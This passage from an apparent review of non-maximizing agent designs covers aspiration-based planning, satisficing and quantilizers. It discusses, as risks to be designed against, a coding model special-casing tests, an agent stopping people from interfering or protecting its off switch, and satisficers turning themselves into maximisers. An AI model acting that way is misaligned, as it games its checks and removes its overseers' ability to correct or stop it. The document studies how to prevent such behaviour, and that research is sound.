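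Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, turn this idea into an algorithm. Their MDP has no reward. Each transition changes one or more metrics, such as the number of apples or the money spent, and more of a metric isn't necessarily better. V_π(s) becomes a list of expected totals, one per metric, and the task is an *aspiration set* of acceptable lists. Someone who wants ten apples or oranges at no more than one euro each would require

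a ≥ 0, o ≥ 0, a + o = 10, c ≤ 10

where a and o count the fruit and c is the total cost. A policy succeeds if its expected totals from the start state meet all four conditions. Miura's floors also restricted expected totals. Dima and colleagues add a method for choosing actions one step at a time so that the totals are certain to meet the restrictions.

### Passing the range from step to step

The method is easiest to follow with one metric, such as a number of apples. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) uses the example of an agent that shops for them. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two-in-three chance of arriving before closing time, or stay at home. At the market it buys either three or six apples. Suppose its aspiration is an expected total of between 2 and 3 apples.

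The agent first works backwards from the end to find which expected totals are feasible. The Bellman equation gives the top of each feasible range, and the same equation with a minimum in place of the maximum gives the bottom.

| Situation | Feasible expected totals |
| --- | --- |
| At the market | 3 to 6 |
| After choosing to walk | 3 to 6 |
| After choosing the bus | 2 to 4 |
| After choosing to stay | 0 |
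| At home, before choosing | 0 to 6 |

The agent then gives each action its own aspiration by shifting the range of 2 to 3 as little as possible to fit inside the action's feasible range, and shrinking it if it is too wide. The bus keeps 2 to 3, walking gets 3 to 4, and staying gets 0.

The agent may now pick any action. If it picks the bus, it can take it with certainty. If it picks walking, it has to mix walking with staying, because walking with certainty would bring home too many apples on average. Walking with probability p gives an expected total between 3p and 4p, which lies within 2 to 3 if p is between 2/3 and 3/4. The algorithm makes the chosen action as likely as possible, so the agent walks with probability 3/4.

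If the agent takes the bus, it needs a new aspiration for each place where it might end up. The midpoint of its current aspiration, 2.5, is a quarter of the way along the bus's feasible range. The same point in the market's feasible range is 3.75, so the agent's aspiration there is centered on 3.75 and runs from 3.25 to 4.25. If it misses the market, its aspiration is 0. The expected total over both cases is between 2.17 and 2.83, which is inside the original range. At the market, the agent can meet its new aspiration by buying six apples with a probability between 1/12 and 5/12, and three otherwise.

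Each step preserves the aspiration passed to it, so the expected total of the whole run must satisfy the original aspiration. This guarantee requires a feasible aspiration, a correct model of the transition probabilities, and a finite environment in which the agent can never return to an earlier state (an acyclic one). Adding a clock to the state makes any task with a time limit acyclic. A correct model is harder to ensure. If the bus actually arrives only half the time, an agent that aims for 3.25 apples at the market will average about 1.6, which is below the range.

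### Several metrics at once

With several metrics, the feasible set is a many-sided shape that can be too complicated to compute. Dima and colleagues approximate it with a *simplex*, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. For d metrics, they choose d + 1 *reference policies*, and each policy's expected totals form one corner. The agent can reach any point inside the simplex by mixing these policies, though the simplex may leave out some feasible totals. If any policy can meet the aspiration, some choice of d + 1 deterministic reference policies gives a simplex that overlaps the aspiration.

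At each step the agent picks one action freely and one toward each corner. It shifts and shrinks the aspiration set for each action. A linear programme then finds the mix that gives the free choice the highest probability while keeping the expected totals in the aspiration set. Such a mix always exists because the corner actions can move the expected totals back toward the set from any side. The designer can also shrink the sets on purpose, which gives the agent more freedom now and less later.

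Evaluating a policy takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, as in ordinary dynamic programming. The work at each step is proportional to the number of actions, grows polynomially with the number of metrics, and doesn't depend on the number of states.

Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, so they measured it. They generated random environments with ten steps, two actions per state and about a million end states, and ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight. With d metrics, the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 trial policies on average, or fewer than 17 for eight metrics. The target was a total of 5 in every metric, which is also what random actions give on average. A target near the edge of the feasible set might take longer to enclose.

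### When the average is acceptable and the outcomes are not

Suppose an agent has two actions, which yield totals of 2 and 8, and its aspiration is a total between 4 and 6. If it chooses each action with probability 1/2, its expected total is 5, in the middle of the range, but every run ends with a total of 2 or 8, both outside the range.

Hitting the range only on average does little harm if the results accumulate. A household that eats five apples a week can store the surplus from a week with eight and lower the next week's target accordingly. It is dangerous if each run matters by itself. If a safe dose of insulin is 4 to 6 units, an agent that injects either 2 or 8 gets the dose wrong every time. In an extreme example from Heitzig, an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial climate on average tosses a weighted coin to choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The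 project's own climate goal concerns the actual temperature, so a guarantee about the expected temperature is not enough.

The designer can restate such a goal as a probability. She adds the running total to the state, as for the game player with a requested score, and uses a metric that is 1 if the run ends between 4 and 6 and 0 otherwise. An aspiration of 0.9 to 1 requires the agent to finish in the range at least 90 per cent of the time. If only 2 and 8 are possible, the highest feasible probability is 0, so the agent can report that the task is impossible. If a third action yields 5, the agent must take it at least 90 per cent of the time. Unlike the cauldron robot, the agent has no reason to keep raising its chance of success once that chance reaches 0.9.

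How the agent carries its aspiration from one step to the next also affects how much the outcomes vary. Suppose it can buy one apple or none on each of two days and needs one in total. If it keeps its aspiration at 1 whenever the chosen action allows, it always ends up with exactly one apple. If it rescales the aspiration to the same relative position in each action's feasible range, it buys an apple with probability 1/2 each day and ends up with none or two half the time. Dima and colleagues use the first method, shifting, which works better here, and suggest favouring actions that keep the variance low.

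### Spending the freedom on safety

An agent with an aspiration set usually has many acceptable policies, whereas a maximiser usually has only one best policy or a few equivalent ones. Dima and colleagues propose choosing among the acceptable policies in a way that makes the agent safer. For instance, the agent could favour actions close to a default policy learned from watching people.

It could also avoid states with a high *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. In bits, the potential of a state that doesn't end the run is

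H(s) = log₂ Σₐ 2^H(s, a)

H(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [H(s′) − log₂ P(s′ | s, a)]

with H = 0 at the end of a run. Suppose a robot can fetch tea through a corridor with two exits or through a control room with 64 buttons, and each exit or button leads to a different outcome for certain. The corridor has a potential of 1 bit and the control room 6 bits. A robot that follows this criterion would tend to use the corridor, even if it has no intention of pressing any buttons. This works against the tendency to keep options open that Turner and colleagues described.

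The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × score), where the score is a weighted sum of the safety criteria. Safer actions are more likely, but some randomness remains. The agent doesn't simply minimise the score, because an incomplete list of criteria would then become another misspecified objective.

Heitzig (2024), in *Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, shows how a plausible criterion can backfire. An agent has seven days to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Heitzig tried two criteria that were supposed to discourage extreme actions:

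| What the agent minimises | Daily harvest |
| --- | --- |
| Distance of its aspiration from the middle of the feasible range | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Size of that day's harvest | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |

The agent harvests the maximum on two days under both criteria, because neither criterion depends on later actions. Disordering potential does depend on them, but Dima and colleagues' numerical tests measured only the search for reference policies, so they provide no evidence about how safely the agents behave.

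Heitzig's later work again gives the agent something to increase. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) explores agents whose explicit task is to empower people and manage the balance of power between humans and AI.

### Trying to learn a target

Before developing the planning algorithm, Heitzig's project tried to adapt Q-learning, which doesn't need a model of the environment. In a simple version, the agent aimed in every state for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from its lowest action value to its highest. It maximised when λ = 1 and minimised when λ = 0.

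In a task where the agent repeatedly chose among slot machines, its return rose in proportion to λ, but in other tasks it didn't. Suppose an agent earns 20 only if it makes the better of two choices twice in a row. With λ = 0.5, it does so a quarter of the time and averages 5, rather than the 10 it would average if its return were proportional to λ. A designer therefore can't tell in advance what return a given λ will produce.

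The researchers then gave the agent a target for the whole run. Subtracting each reward from the target as it arrives can make the average total too high, because a large reward can overshoot. Suppose the target is 10, and the first step is equally likely to bring 15 and end the run or to bring 1 and leave another 9 available. The agent ends with 15 or 10, which averages 12.5 instead of 10. Rescaling the target, much as the shopping agent does, avoids this error because the agent aims for less after the smaller reward.

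Rescaling depends on accurate estimates of the action values, though, whereas ordinary Q-learning only has to identify the best action. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agents chose maximising actions and overshot. They later compensated by avoiding rewards towards the end of each run. Subtraction was more stable. A revised method that learned upper and lower bounds separately eventually made rescaling work as well as subtraction on the slot machines and in a boat-racing grid world, but it did poorly in an empty grid. These difficulties led Heitzig to switch to planning with a known model. Based on preliminary experiments, Dima and colleagues still consider learning viable for a single metric.

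### Satisficing

Simon's satisficing agent also doesn't seek the maximum. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) gives the standard version, in which the agent tries actions at random until one has an average reward above the aspiration level, then keeps choosing it. A satisficer has only a lower limit, so it would accept the maximum just as readily, while an aspiration set can also have an upper limit.

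Tamatsukuri and Takahashi study a variant that scores each action by

number of tries × (average reward − aspiration level)

and picks the highest score. Suppose the agent has tried action A seven times with an average reward of 0.4, and action B twice with an average of 0.6.

| Aspiration level | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | −2.1 | −0.2 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | A |

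When neither action is good enough, the agent prefers the one it knows less about, since it might be better. When both are good enough, it prefers the one it has tested more. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if some action really is above the aspiration level, the agent eventually chooses only such actions.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) shows that the agent never settles on an action if none is good enough. For example, if the aspiration level is 1 and two actions have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, their scores balance when the agent spends 60 per cent of its tries on the better action and 40 per cent on the worse one, and it continues this way forever. In the paper's simulations, adjusting the aspiration level to fit the evidence reduced the loss. A planner with a correct model can avoid the problem by checking at the start whether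 its aspiration level is feasible.

An advantage of satisficing is that an agent can tell how well it is doing. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025), which applies the same approach to problems where the best action depends on the context, notes that an agent can observe how far its rewards fall short of its aspiration, but not how far they fall short of the best possible rewards.

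People who write software agents often choose satisficing without being told to. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 agents that computer science students wrote for a shopping task and for Monopoly. The students were graded on performance and had unlimited computing power, yet none implemented the exact optimum. Judges found that about three-quarters of the agents dealt with the most urgent goals first, stopped at a good enough result, and lowered their standards when necessary. This matches a theory by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which people adjust their aspirations as they learn what is possible.

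### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's idea and gave the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what people usually do, and ranks them by the proxy reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative frequencies from the base distribution.

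No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any harm that the proxy leaves out, therefore,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base distribution / q

If people cause a crash once in 10,000 trades, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 1,000 trades, whereas a maximiser might cause one on every trade.

Take the earlier coding model, whose attempts were mostly careless, with 20 per cent careful work and 1 per cent special-casing. A quantilizer that ranks these approaches by their chance of passing gives the following results:

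| q | Special-casing | Tests passed | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 62% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 64% | 54% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 78% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 95% | 0% |

The quantilizer's best result is 57 per cent, well above the best of about 39 per cent with the penalty on distance from the pretrained model. The quantilizer eliminates careless attempts while making special-casing only five times as common. But the designer still has to choose q, and the pass rate is as misleading a guide to that choice as it was for λ.

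According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the bound holds only if there is a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. Without one, large hidden benefits in some of people's actions could offset large hidden harms in others, so an acceptable average would be little evidence that the actions at the top of the ranking are acceptable. In that case only pure imitation has a guarantee.

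Carey also tested quantilizers on a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed proxy reward. Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the true reward. But a quantilizer did much better than imitating people only for the hopping robot, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car task and on pinball, which was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

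The bound is also hard to keep over many steps. If an agent quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.5, a sequence of 20 actions can become about a million times as likely as in the base distribution. To avoid this, the agent would have to rank whole policies, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Does "good enough" rule out extremes?

An aspiration set, like a reward, gives no protection against harms it leaves out, so even a modest target can permit terrible policies. One critic of Heitzig's approach pointed out that an agent asked for a few trillion paper clips, and no more, might still find that the most certain way to make them is to stop people from interfering.

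Heitzig agrees that giving up maximisation isn't enough to make an agent safe. He thinks dangerous policies may be too common among the acceptable ones for a random choice to avoid them, so he wants explicit safety criteria. He also suggests that people might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. He accepts that Turner's arguments about power-seeking apply to satisficers and quantilizers, but doubts they apply to his agents, because the arguments seem to assume a random choice among policies; this reply depends on finding safety criteria that work.

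The algorithm itself can also push an agent to extremes. If the shopping agent has an exact target of 2.5 apples and happens to choose walking, every total it can then reach is at least 3, so it has to buy as few apples as possible. In a more dangerous task, minimising or maximising from then on could be harmful. A designer can reduce this risk by using moderate reference policies instead of the most extreme ones, but the agent will then be unable to meet some feasible targets.

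### Could the agent build a maximiser?

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. If its plan is complicated and rewriting its own code is easy, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to reach its threshold. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a very reliable way to forbid this.

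A satisficer could do this, but the argument doesn't show that it would, since any other plan that reaches the threshold is equally acceptable to it. Armstrong later described the deeper problem as undefined behaviour, because a threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose.

One commenter proposed an agent that gets a utility of 1 if the expected number of paper clips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would not turn itself into a paper clip maximiser, because a maximiser would make far more than 11. Armstrong replied that the agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. This objection doesn't apply to an agent with an aspiration of 8 to 11, because it doesn't maximise its chance of staying in the range.

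An agent told to reach a range could still build a helper that maximises. If the helper maximised the probability of making between 8 and 11 paper clips, it would satisfy the upper limit but, like the cauldron robot, have reasons to keep checking and to protect its off switch. Heitzig's project acknowledges that an agent might cause others to maximise, but leaves a rule against this outside its scope.
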